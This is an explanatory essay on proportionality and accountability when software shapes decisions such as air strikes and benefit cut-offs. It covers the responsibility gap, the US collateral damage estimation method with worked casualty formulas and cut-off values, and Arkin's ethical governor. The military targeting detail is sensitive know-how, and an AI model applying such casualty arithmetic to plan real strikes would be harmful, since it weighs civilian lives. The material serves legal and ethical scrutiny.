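# Proportionality and accountability in high-stakes automated decisions

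## What proportionality and accountability mean

Proportionality is the legal idea that the harm a decision causes must not outweigh the purpose it serves. Courts apply it to surveillance, police powers and welfare rules, and armed forces apply it to air strikes. Accountability means that some person or body has to explain the decision afterwards and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Both ideas were developed for human decision-makers, but software now does part of the work, ranking targets for air strikes, flagging benefit claims as suspicious, closing accounts and braking cars. Often it is a decision-support system, which recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. This makes both ideas harder to apply. Proportionality requires weighing things with no common unit, while software runs on numbers and rules. People also usually blame whoever did the weighing, which is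 harder when a program did some of it.

### Proportionality in attack

The law of armed conflict allows some attacks that kill civilians. It forbids aiming at civilians, and it forbids attacks on military targets when the expected harm to civilians is too great. States first wrote this second limit into a treaty in 1977. Article 51(5)(b) of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (ICRC, 1977) forbids an attack if the attacker may expect it to kill or injure civilians, or damage civilian objects, to a degree "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

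The advantage has to be military. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) explains that political, economic and speculative gains do not count. Indirect harm does count if the attacker could have foreseen it. For example, if bombing a power station stops a city's water purification and people then die of disease, those deaths count if they were foreseeable. The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged on what could be known beforehand. A strike may therefore be lawful even if it kills many people whom nobody could have known about, and unlawful even if by luck it kills nobody.

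Precautions come first. Article 57(2)(a) gives those who plan or decide on an attack these duties, in this order:

1. Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one.
2. Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it.
3. Refrain from the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

Gillard notes that armed forces may vary the sequence but not the substance. So the balancing applies to whatever harm careful planning could not remove. Suppose a commander can hit a fuel depot at noon, with six workers nearby, or at midnight with none, for the same military gain. Striking at noon breaks the duty to minimise harm, even if the depot is important enough that six deaths would not have been excessive. After the decision, Article 57(2)(b) still requires the attackers to cancel or suspend the attack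 if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

The treaty sets no numerical threshold for "excessive". International lawyers mostly rely instead on the judgment of an imagined "reasonable military commander". *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel's account of a 2016 expert meeting in Quebec, discusses a committee that proposed this standard when it reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The committee thought commanders might disagree in close cases but would generally agree when harm was clearly disproportionate. In the Galić case, judges at the same tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances could have expected from the information at hand.

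In an example from Israel's High Court, soldiers may shoot back at a sniper on a porch even if a civilian is harmed, but they may not bomb the building from the air and hit scores of residents and passers-by. Military manuals mostly use similarly clear cases. Gisel's examples from them include bombarding a village because of one sniper (disproportionate) and striking an ammunition dump with a farmer ploughing beside it (proportionate). Commanders need help with less clear cases, where the answer depends on the war. The experts in Quebec agreed that destroying an identical tank can be worth more in one conflict than in another, so the amount of civilian harm the law tolerates for it also varies.

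Whether a state's resort to war is proportionate is a separate question. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) examines it for self-defence against an armed attack.

### The civil proportionality test

Outside war, courts use proportionality to decide whether a state may interfere with someone's rights. The wording differs between countries, but the usual test has four steps. It could apply to a city that stops a household's housing benefit when a program flags the household for possible fraud.

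1. Legitimate aim. The interference must serve a purpose that the law accepts. Preventing fraud qualifies.
2. Suitability. The measure must actually help. If the flags are little better than random, stopping payments does not catch fraud and the measure fails here.
3. Necessity. No milder measure would do the job as well. Asking the household for documents before cutting it off might.
4. Fair balance. Even the mildest effective measure can cost too much. Evicting a family to recover a small sum is the sort of result this step exists to stop.

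A measure must pass every step, and the state generally has to justify it. The standard is stricter when police use lethal force. Gillard summarises international human rights law as requiring that such force be absolutely necessary for a legitimate objective and strictly proportionate to achieving it.

The two tests have some similar steps. Verifying that a target is military resembles the question about legitimate aim, and choosing the least harmful weapon resembles necessity. The tests differ mainly in how the harm arises and who checks the decision. A commander does not want the civilian deaths and has to forecast them, often with poor information. A city that stops a payment intends to stop it, knows whose payment it is, and can usually reverse the decision. The household can also go to court, where a judge can ask for the file and work through the steps of the test. People who survive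 an air strike rarely get that chance. What the commander knew usually stays secret, and Gisel describes the case law on disproportionate attacks as too scant to give much concrete guidance.

This matters for software because appeals are one of the main ways people discover that a system is faulty. In civil life, someone who finds out they were wrongly flagged at least has a right to complain. But if a system wrongly estimates how many people sleep in a building, a complaint may never reach the system's developers.

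### Three ways of encoding a judgement

To encode a judgement is to put part of it into numbers, rules or software. There are three ways to do this, and they leave people with very different jobs. The invented city can use any of them:

- It can replace the judgement. The program stops payment whenever the suspected overpayment exceeds €1,000 and no child lives at the address. Nobody weighs anything in the individual case. Whoever wrote the rule did the weighing once, for everyone.
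- It can compute the inputs. The program estimates what the household owes and how likely it is to lose its home without the benefit. A caseworker reads both figures and decides.
- It can set a threshold that changes who decides. If the estimated risk of eviction is above 20 per cent, the case goes to a senior officer. Below that, a junior clerk may stop the payment alone.

The same options exist in war. Roscini distinguishes autonomous weapons, which replace people in some functions, from systems that assist people, but notes that the line can blur because much depends on how a force configures and commands the system. Gisel's report covers tools that help calculate expected civilian harm and the practice of sending a decision up the chain of command when that harm is large. Such thresholds include casualty cut-off values, the numbers of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs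 higher approval.

Replacing the judgement is the most demanding of these, because the programmer has to fix an exchange rate between unlike things, such as lives and military targets, or hardship and euros. Gillard holds that neither civilian harm nor military advantage can be measured with mathematical precision. If the value of a tank depends on the war, any fixed table of values will be wrong in some cases. Roscini argues similarly that necessity and proportionality in self-defence depend so heavily on context that they would be very hard to turn into code. In civil settings, a fixed rule does have the advantage that a court can read and examine it.

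Computing the inputs looks more innocent, and often is. A commander with a decent estimate of who is in a building is better placed than one who guesses. But an estimate contains choices that the person reading it may never see. A tool that counts only deaths from blast and fragments leaves out the people who later die of bad water, although the law includes foreseeable deaths of that sort. Probability causes trouble as well. A one-in-ten chance of killing ten people and the certainty of killing one both average out at one expected death:

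0.1 × 10 = 1 × 1 = 1

The treaty does not settle whether a commander should treat these as equal. Some lawyers whom Gisel cites would weigh each value together with its likelihood. That is sensible, but a single average on a screen hides the separate values and likelihoods that the commander would need to weigh.

A threshold determines which cases senior people review, not which actions are proportionate. Staff may misread it as a limit and treat anything below it as approved. A strike that would kill two civilians to destroy an empty truck may be excessive even if the threshold for review is ten civilian deaths. An error in an estimate can also keep a case from being reviewed. If a program puts the risk of eviction at 15 per cent when it is really 40, and the threshold lies between the two, the case never reaches the senior officer who has the authority to catch the mistake.

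### Blame, liability and explanation

Accountability includes moral responsibility, liability, and a duty to explain, and one can exist without another. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives control as its usual condition, meaning that a person must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely, and have real alternatives to choose from. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. It can exist without moral blame, as when a manufacturer owes damages for a defective product although nobody was careless. The duty to explain requires an account of what happened, what information was used, and why.

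If the city's program confuses two people with the same name and a family loses its flat, the city may have to compensate the family whoever was at fault. The clerk who approved the cut-off after seeing only a red flag on a screen probably deserves little blame. Even with compensation, the family would still not know why it happened, and that explanation may be the hardest thing to get. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that the more complex a system is, the harder it becomes to work out afterwards who was responsible. Blame can also fall wrongly on a human operator who barely controlled the system that failed, which Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

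The law of war separates these things too. The experts in Gisel's report stressed that the duty not to launch disproportionate attacks falls primarily on the parties to the conflict, and that a party can break it without any individual being guilty of a crime. If an army gives an inexperienced officer decisions beyond their competence, the inexperience may count in the officer's favour at a criminal trial, but it does not excuse the army. The bar for a war crime is also higher than for a breach of the duty, because the statute of the International Criminal Court requires harm that is "clearly" excessive.

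### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harmful outcome. Matthias, who coined the phrase for machines that learn, starts from how people ordinarily assign blame for machines. The operator is responsible for what a device does when it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault. The manufacturer in effect transfers control of the device to the user through the operating manual.

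Learning machines upset this arrangement because their behaviour changes after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so a costly meeting goes ahead without him. The owner gave no bad command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the elevator would learn from the building. The failure is not simply poor engineering either, because a system that learns by trial and error while in use must be free to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face outcomes for which nobody deserves blame because nobody had enough control.

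Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and his argument loses some force when they are separated. A legislature can make the building's owner pay for the missed meeting without anyone having to prove fault. Matthias mentions tax and insurance as ways of spreading the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings. There may still be no one to blame for the particular outcome, but most people could probably accept that for a missed meeting.

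Killing is another matter. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Enemies are owed that much as human beings, and their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. Sparrow then imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and looks for someone to put on trial:

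- The programmers may have warned the army that the system could choose wrong targets. And the more the machine learns for itself, the less its choices are theirs.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending it, as an artillery officer does with shells that may land off target. Sparrow allows this comparison for existing weapons. It fails, in his view, once the machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then take the punishment for decisions that he or she did not control.
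- The machine cannot answer for anything, because punishment requires a being that can suffer.

Using such weapons is therefore unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. Sparrow accepts that every war has accidents for which no one is to blame, but he objects to weapons that make such accidents typical. He also denies that having a human approve each shot solves the problem. A pilot who fires because a computer labelled an aircraft hostile is relying on that label, and if it was wrong, it is unclear how much of the blame is the pilot's. This version of the argument doesn't require the weapon to be autonomous, so it also applies to the decision-support systems that armies already use.

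Some philosophers reply that there is no responsibility gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's argument is flawed and that nothing is wrong in principle with autonomous weapons. One form of this reply is that either the machine truly decides, and so is a responsible agent, or the decisions belong to the people who built and sent it. Sparrow answers that there are cases in between, such as child soldiers, who make real choices but are not fully responsible for them. This example also seems to count against him, because people still blame the adults who armed the children. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for the answer in the military chain of command, which already spreads responsibility across ranks.

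Much of this dispute is about whether someone who releases an unpredictable machine is to blame for everything it then does. They plausibly are for known kinds of failure. An officer who knows that a system misidentifies one vehicle in fifty, and uses it near a busy road, has accepted that risk just as the artillery officer has. The argument for blame is weaker for failures that nobody foresaw, and weaker still when dozens of designers, testers, buyers and officers each made a small, defensible choice.

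Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept much of Sparrow's argument and propose to close the gap by agreement. Before an autonomous weapon is used, a person of high standing, such as a president or a general, would accept responsibility for whatever it does, as a ship's captain answers for the crew. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It differs from scapegoating because the person consents beforehand, knowing that the machine may do something unexpected. If nobody consents, the weapon would not be used.

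The proposal gives a senior person a strong reason to insist on testing if the threat of punishment is real, which is doubtful for a sitting president. It also ensures that there is someone to punish. It does less for the relatives. On Sparrow's account, they are owed reasons as well as the name of someone responsible, but the person who signed may not know why the machine fired. That person's responsibility seems closer to liability than to blame. Requirements of meaningful human control instead call for people to keep understanding and influencing a system enough to be responsible for what it does.

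## The US method for estimating civilian harm before a strike

The United States began putting part of the proportionality judgement into numbers long before armies used modern AI. Before a planned strike, trained analysts estimate how many civilian casualties it is likely to cause. US forces call this collateral damage estimation (CDE), where "collateral damage" means unintended harm to civilians and their property. For years, commanders compared the estimate with a casualty cut-off value to see who had to approve the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military body, set out the method in detail in a 2015 instruction to all US commands, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, which the Pentagon has since released.

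An analyst can follow the method with printed tables and a calculator, although US forces also have software for it. The resulting estimate informs the commander's judgement but doesn't replace it. The method also sets a threshold for the estimate that determines who makes the decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff stress that the estimate is one consideration among several, alongside the aims of the operation, the law of war, the risk to friendly troops and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how forces may attack). Any of these may outweigh the estimate.

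### Five questions and five levels

The instruction boils the method down to five questions that somebody must answer before an attack. In plainer words:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected sites or hazards such as toxic chemicals within reach of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
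4. If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause?
5. Is that harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does the decision have to go to a higher level of command?

The questions roughly follow the order of the treaty's precautions, which are to verify, minimise, then weigh. But the fifth question combines a legal judgement, whether the expected harm is excessive, with an administrative one, whether the decision needs to go to a higher commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff repeat only the administrative part in their appendix on casualty estimates. The appendix also restates the rule against excessive harm, so commanders still have to apply it, but the calculation doesn't help them do so.

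Analysts work through up to five levels. At Levels 1 to 4 they draw a hazard area around the target and look for civilian people or buildings inside it. If they find none, the result is "low" and the analysis stops. The strike can then go ahead as far as this method is concerned, under whatever restrictions belong to that level. If they do find some, the result is "high" and they move to the next level. The levels differ in how much detail goes into the hazard area:

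- Level 1 uses an area large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. The analyst also confirms that someone has identified the target, that the rules allow an attack on it, and whether it serves civilians as well.
- Level 2 assumes a guided weapon without choosing a particular one.
- Level 3 uses the specific weapon that planners have in mind.
- Level 4 takes account of the kinds of building nearby.
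- Level 5 estimates the number of casualties.

At the first four levels, "high" only means that the analyst has more work to do. "Low" is easier to misread, because at Level 5 it means that the estimate does not exceed the cut-off value. If the cut-off were 30, a strike with 25 expected casualties would count as low.

The size of the hazard area also depends on a judgement about acceptable risk. At Levels 1 to 3 the Joint Chiefs of Staff set the edge where a person standing unprotected in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. If forty people were shopping at an open-air market just beyond that edge, nearly four of them could in principle expect serious wounds, yet the result would be "low" and nobody would count them. One reason to draw a line somewhere is that each further level restricts how forces may carry out the attack, which the Joint Chiefs treat as adding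 risk to the mission and sometimes to friendly troops. But a commander who sees only the circle on the image, or only the word "low", cannot tell that it depends on a choice of 10 per cent rather than a lower threshold such as 1 per cent.

### The casualty estimate

Analysts reach Level 5 when the earlier levels cannot produce a "low". They also have to go there in some cases regardless, for example when the target serves both military and civilian purposes, or when the enemy may be holding civilians there as human shields. They list every affected building or open space and calculate for each:

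casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The affected area is the building's length times its width times its number of floors, times the share of the building inside the hazard area. The number of people comes from a table for the country or region, which gives figures for each type of building (homes, schools, hospitals, shops) during the day, at night and on special occasions such as religious holidays. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, depending mainly on the weapon, whether people are indoors, and how close they are to the explosion. Analysts add up the results, include any human shields and any specialist estimates for floods or toxic releases, and round up.

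This example uses invented numbers. A military target stands near a block of flats and a shop. The block measures 50 by 40 feet and has three floors, for a total of 6,000 square feet, half of which is in the hazard area. The shop has 4,000 square feet, a quarter of which is in the hazard area.

| | Affected area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft, day | People per 1,000 sq ft, night | Casualty factor | Estimate, day | Estimate, night |
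|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flats | 3,000 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| Shop | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Total, rounded up | | | | | 9 | 18 |

What happens next depends on the cut-off value in the rules of engagement:

- If the cut-off is 20, both estimates are within it. The target is "CDE 5 Low" at any hour.
- If it is 10, only the daytime estimate is within it. The target is still "CDE 5 Low", but the analyst adds the restriction "Day attack only".
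- If it is 5, both estimates exceed it. The target becomes "CDE 5-High", and approval has to come from the secretary of defense or the president, unless they have delegated that authority.

The flats, the shop and the expected harm are the same in all three cases, which differ only in who must approve the strike or when it may happen. The calculation cannot determine whether the harm is excessive, because it does not include military advantage. An analyst would fill in the same worksheet the same way for an enemy headquarters and a shed of spare tyres. Eighteen casualties might be lawful in a strike on the headquarters but would almost certainly be excessive in a strike on the shed, whatever the cut-off.

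The cut-off could roughly account for military advantage, because commands set different values for different targets. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who had been a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily, a trade publication, that the value was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Someone senior had therefore already decided how to weigh civilian lives against a whole category of target. This is close to the fixed exchange rate that a fully automated judgement would need, except that an officer could ask to exceed it.

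### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff are frank about the gaps. They warn staff never to present a Level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count, and they list several things that the method does not cover:

- Passers-by, such as people walking down the street or cars on the road, unless analysts can predict their presence with reasonable certainty.
- Secondary explosions, when a strike sets off a weapons cache or fuel tanks.
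- Weapon malfunctions and unknown delivery errors. Analysts assume that the weapon works as designed.
- Direct-fire weapons such as tank cannon and most aircraft guns, for which the instruction doesn't require an estimate at all. The law of war still applies to them.

An earlier version, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), does not list secondary explosions among its limitations. The 2015 version includes the warning, and it predates one of the deadliest US strikes of the campaign against Islamic State. In March 2017 a US aircraft bombed a building in west Mosul, Iraq, to kill two snipers on the second floor. According to the Pentagon's investigation, which Defense Daily summarises, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of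 the building for the previous two days. John Richardson, the general with authority over the strike, did not know civilians were inside, and the investigating officer, Matthew Isler, concluded that Richardson would not have approved the strike if he had.

The method did not cover the explosives in Mosul, but analysts are supposed to estimate who is in a building, and the information about civilians there was contradictory. Because the law judges an attack by what the attacker could have known, the harder legal question is whether the planners did everything feasible to find out who was there, which refining the formula would not answer.

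In a footnote to the first of the five questions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff report, from operational feedback and without figures, that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The calculation offers almost no protection against this error, because the casualty worksheet leaves out people inside a purely military target, apart from any human shields. If intelligence officers mistake a family home for a command post, the estimate will not include the family. If the house is also far enough from its neighbours, an analyst who follows the method correctly will report "low" at Level 1.

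The 2015 revision also reworded the question about identification, because identifying the target is not primarily the CDE analyst's job. Analysts should confirm that somebody has identified the target, and must stop if nobody has. They also check the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals and schools. This division of labour is reasonable, since an analyst working from a map and a table of population densities has little basis for reassessing an intelligence finding. But it means the estimate depends on other people having identified the target correctly, and misidentification is the most common cause of disaster.

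Other features of the method push the estimate upwards. Analysts round up, use cautious values for a weapon's reach, and count everyone in a dual-use building as a civilian unless intelligence shows otherwise. The instruction alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the estimates are too high or too low on average. That would require comparing them with the harm that strikes caused.

### Whether anyone checks the estimates

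Marc Garlasco, who helped select targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that the US military never checks the civilian deaths it predicts against the actual ones, partly because it stopped ground investigations in 2015. He recalled using old census figures for Iraq in 2003, which biased the population estimates from the start. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff in 2010, said that predicted and actual harm differ and that the Pentagon needs statistics on this to calibrate its tools.

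The Pentagon answered that such statistics are impractical. Civilian deaths have many causes, including what the enemy does, and a spokesman, Mike Howard, argued that nobody can isolate the contribution of one tool. That is a fair objection to judging the software by total civilian deaths, but a weaker one to the comparison Garlasco and Lewis want, which only requires checking a strike's estimate against a decent count of the dead. Counting is difficult in enemy territory, but Garlasco had done it there for the UN.

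The military would have its own reasons to want the comparison. Garlasco pointed out that if the estimates are too high, commanders are holding back from strikes they could lawfully carry out. Defense Daily has also published the argument that recalibration would give forces more freedom in such cases and correct estimates that are too low.

The method provides for accountability fairly well before a strike. The casualty cut-off determines who must approve the strike, and analysts must record their assumptions in the target's electronic folder and tell the commander about them. The commander must also be told if the imagery is more than 90 days old. Accountability is weakest after the strike. At the time of Defense Daily's report, when Lloyd Austin was defense secretary, the Pentagon had authority to spend $3 million a year on payments to people its operations had harmed, but it had paid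 nothing the year before.

### Where the cut-off values came from

There is good evidence that the United States used numerical limits well before 2011, the year some accounts give for the introduction of cut-off values. Gersten, who ran the cell operating Predator drones at the start of the war in Afghanistan, traces the cut-off values to the war's first day, 7 October 2001. A Predator had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving a house in Kandahar. A lawyer at US Central Command in Florida saw four unidentified people nearby and told the general in charge not to fire. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and the United States never caught him.

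According to Gersten's account in Defense Daily, Central Command held a conference a few months later to agree on limits in advance, mainly so that lawyers and other second-guessers could not stop a commander in the moment. If the limit was six and there were four people around the target, the commander could go ahead. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq the limit was 30. The term "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" was in use by 2011. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's general guidance from 2009 uses only the term "collateral damage thresholds", while the same passage in the 2015 version names the cut-off value. The practice therefore seems to date from 2001 to 2003, and the 2011 date is better evidence for when the name was in use.

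Later limits were often much lower than 30. For much of Barack Obama's presidency the limit for most targets was zero, until commanders relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. David Deptula, a retired general who directed the air operations centre in 2001, thinks a limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

### Do the numbers anchor judgement?

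Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar, argued in 2026 that cut-off values change how commanders think as well as who decides, through anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later judgements towards it. A commander who knows that 15 civilian casualties need no further approval may come to see 14 as normal and stop looking for a way to reduce the figure to 3. Dorsey's main concern is that commanders will stop looking, because they have a duty to minimise harm before they weigh it against military advantage. A limit on the harm they can accept without further approval draws their attention to the weighing and makes civilian deaths look routine.

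Geoffrey Corn, who also writes on the law of war, holds that the cut-off values were never meant to define how much harm is acceptable, but to prompt a commander to refer the decision to a higher authority. The 2015 instruction mostly supports this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a high result by its consequence for approval, and they leave proportionality to the commander's judgement. But they also call the cut-off the "primary decision aid" at Level 5, and say commanders use the estimate to determine whether they can strike as well as who may approve. Gersten's account of the cut-off's origin conflicts more strongly with Corn's view. If it is accurate, the cut-off began as a way to end arguments about proportionality, and a commander whose estimate fell below it was meant to take that as permission to strike.

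These views are compatible because Corn describes the rule's purpose, while Dorsey describes its likely effect on the people who use it. There is little evidence for that effect, however. Psychologists have documented anchoring in general, but the claim that it distorts strike decisions rests on inference and on recollections like Gersten's. Nobody seems to have tested it on commanders using cut-off values.

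Anchoring would also affect how people see low limits. If a limit of 30 makes 25 deaths seem ordinary, a limit of zero should make even one seem to need a special reason. Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily that civilian harm falls when the limit is 1 or 5 and grows as the limit rises. He did not give figures there, and stricter limits may come with other forms of caution. But if he is right, the critics have a good argument against high limits and a much weaker one against low ones.

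Sarah Holewinski, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018 and later ran the Washington office of Human Rights Watch, gave a different reason for keeping the values. She sees them as a "forcing mechanism". Before a campaign begins, someone has to say how many civilian casualties are acceptable, and without a number or something similar, that conversation may never happen. On this view, the benefit comes from senior officials setting the limit, whether or not anyone later asks to exceed it.

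In 2015 and 2016 Gersten sometimes telephoned Austin, then head of Central Command, in the middle of the night for authority to go up to 15. By Gersten's account, Austin said yes every time and told Gersten to do what seemed best. Gersten may have called only about strong cases, and the need to call may have deterred officers from pursuing weak ones. But an approval that is always given adds little scrutiny. It mainly puts a more senior name on the decision, which still helps anyone trying to find out who was responsible.

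The Pentagon dropped cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018. Howard told Defense Daily that it had not found them "either effective or useful". Garlasco did not regret their removal, because a limit on anticipated deaths means little if nobody can trust the estimate, and thought that a wider programme of training, tracking and investigation had replaced them. Woods would have worried less about the change if the military had a reliable way of learning from its mistakes, but did not believe it had one. The dispute has continued since the US dropped the rule, partly because of the limits reported in Gaza.

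The 2015 instruction is therefore no longer in force. The version that Defense Daily reported as current, CJCSI 3160.01C, drops the cut-off values and is classified. Since the 2015 text defines "CDE 5-High" as an estimate above the cut-off, the classified version must either define it in some other way or do without it. The public cannot tell which, or how many expected casualties now send a strike to a more senior officer. The 2018 change attracted little notice, and any later revision might be just as hard to see. The earlier texts are easier to find. For example, lawyers filed the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing on the method, as an exhibit in Al-Aulaqi v. Obama, a lawsuit over the targeting of a US citizen abroad.

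## Programs that judge proportionality

The US method estimates civilian harm and leaves the weighing to a commander. A few researchers have tried to program the weighing too. The best-known attempt is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed with colleagues and described in reports from 2007 to 2009. The US Army's research office paid for part of the work. The governor is a program inside an armed robot. It checks every attack the robot is about to make and blocks the ones that break its rules. Arkin borrowed the name from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits.

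In *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Schneier quotes Arkin's description of the first steps in this work as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

### The ethical governor

The governor makes four checks, and the robot may fire only if the attack passes all of them:

1. Has the robot identified the target? Software turns sensor readings and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as whether the target is near a hospital. Each identification has a certainty score, which must reach a threshold that someone sets before the mission.
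2. Does any prohibition apply? Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Each one is a logical formula, and a single true formula blocks the attack.
3. Does any obligation apply? An obligation is an order to attack, for example that the robot must engage enemy convoys. If there is none, the robot holds its fire even when nothing forbids the attack.
4. Is there a way to attack that keeps the harm acceptable for a target of this importance?

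Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, explain the third check partly as a way to assign responsibility. The check links every shot to an order that a person wrote.

The prohibitions show how a rule can change on its way into code. One of them has a description taken from the law, which forbids attacks on cultural property such as religious buildings. The formula that the program evaluates is:

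TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

The formula extends the description's protection of the building to any enemy standing near it. This is the safer error for civilians, but whoever wrote the formula and whoever decided what distance counts as near made a new rule.

The fourth check, on proportionality, begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The program tries each position from which the robot could release it and rejects those that would break a prohibition. It estimates the "carnage" for the rest, a total that covers damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops. It keeps the position with the least carnage and looks up whether that much harm is acceptable given the target's military necessity, a priority from 1 to 5. If the harm is too great, the program repeats the search with a less effective weapon.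 If no weapons are left, the robot does not attack.

The lookup table contains the proportionality judgement. Priority 1 justifies no collateral damage, priority 2 a low amount, priorities 3 and 4 a medium amount, and priority 5 a high amount. Arkin's group made up these values for the demonstration, but the structure is flawed whatever the values are. Since "high" is the last category, no attack on a priority-5 target can fail for causing too much harm, whereas the treaty makes no such exception for important targets.

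The group tested the governor in its own simulator, MissionLab, with a drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. The drone's underlying program tried to attack every enemy it identified, so the governor had attacks to block. In the first scenario, modelled on a 2006 incident in which the US military held its fire, enemy fighters gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. The rule about cultural landmarks blocked the attack, so the proportionality step never ran.

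In the second scenario, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The program rejected bomb positions that would have damaged the hospital or the flats and found one that spared both. It allowed the attack even though the people in the taxi might die, because a priority-2 target justified a low amount of harm.

The taxi also exposes a gap in the search for a less harmful option. In the simulation's invented weapon data, the bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and can hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. One Hellfire has a 20 per cent chance and a radius of 20 feet. If the drone fired all four missiles, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed is:

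1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

Some commanders would accept 59 per cent to spare the taxi, and others could reasonably refuse, but the duty to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons requires them to consider that option. The published algorithm doesn't evaluate it, because it checks the bomb first and stops at the first weapon with an acceptable result.

Both scenarios show that the program follows its rules. They are weak evidence about whether it would work in combat, because Arkin's group assumed that robots would eventually identify targets accurately. The group also didn't compare the governor's choices with those of human commanders.

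### The responsibility advisor

A second component deals with the responsibility gap. Arkin and colleagues agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for a robot's killings, but think this is achievable if the system makes the assignment explicit before the mission. Their answer to Matthias is to keep opaque machine learning out of the parts that apply the rules. The prototype "responsibility advisor" leads the operator through five steps:

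1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and a server checks them.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The program shows each obligation to use force in plain language, with related cases from the news. The operator accepts them one at a time.
4. The program does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.
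5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

An operator may also overrule the governor. One person can stop an attack immediately, without giving reasons. Allowing an attack that the governor has blocked requires codes from two people, ideally the operator and a direct superior. The operator must first read and tick off every rule that the attack would break, and the system sends a record to lawyers in the US military and to international authorities. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that this would "hopefully" discourage illegal attacks. The 2009 design also includes the option of leaving out the override that allows blocked attacks, so that the system could err only by not firing.

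The design handles both kinds of override with one logical operation, the exclusive or. The robot may fire if the governor permits it or the operator overrides, but not if both are true. That works for a single moment. But if an operator cancels an attack and a civilian appears seconds later, the governor withdraws its permission too, and the formula then allows the robot to fire because only the override is still active. The two-person rule would presumably prevent this in a finished system.

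The group had built only part of the advisor when it ran a feasibility test, in which an experimenter played an inexperienced user. One scenario was the cemetery. The other came from helicopter footage in which a crew shoots three insurgents planting a bomb and then receives an order to kill the wounded survivor. The advisor displayed the relevant rules in both scenarios. The group left for later experiments whether operators who read such screens obey the law more often. Arkin did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design, and told Hyman that it gives researchers little or no feedback on finished projects.

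The advisor settles who is accountable before the mission more explicitly than most systems do, and the operator knows more about what they are accepting than the general who signs Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check". But the operator accepts responsibility for a proportionality judgment that somebody else made. Arkin and colleagues say that people who write the rules, or translate them into code, carry great responsibility, and that developers must accept it for each constraint, but the prototype collects only the operator's name. An operator who has clicked through the screens could be blamed for a table of acceptable harm that they had no power to change, which is close to what Elish means by a moral crumple zone.

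### Setting the limits in advance

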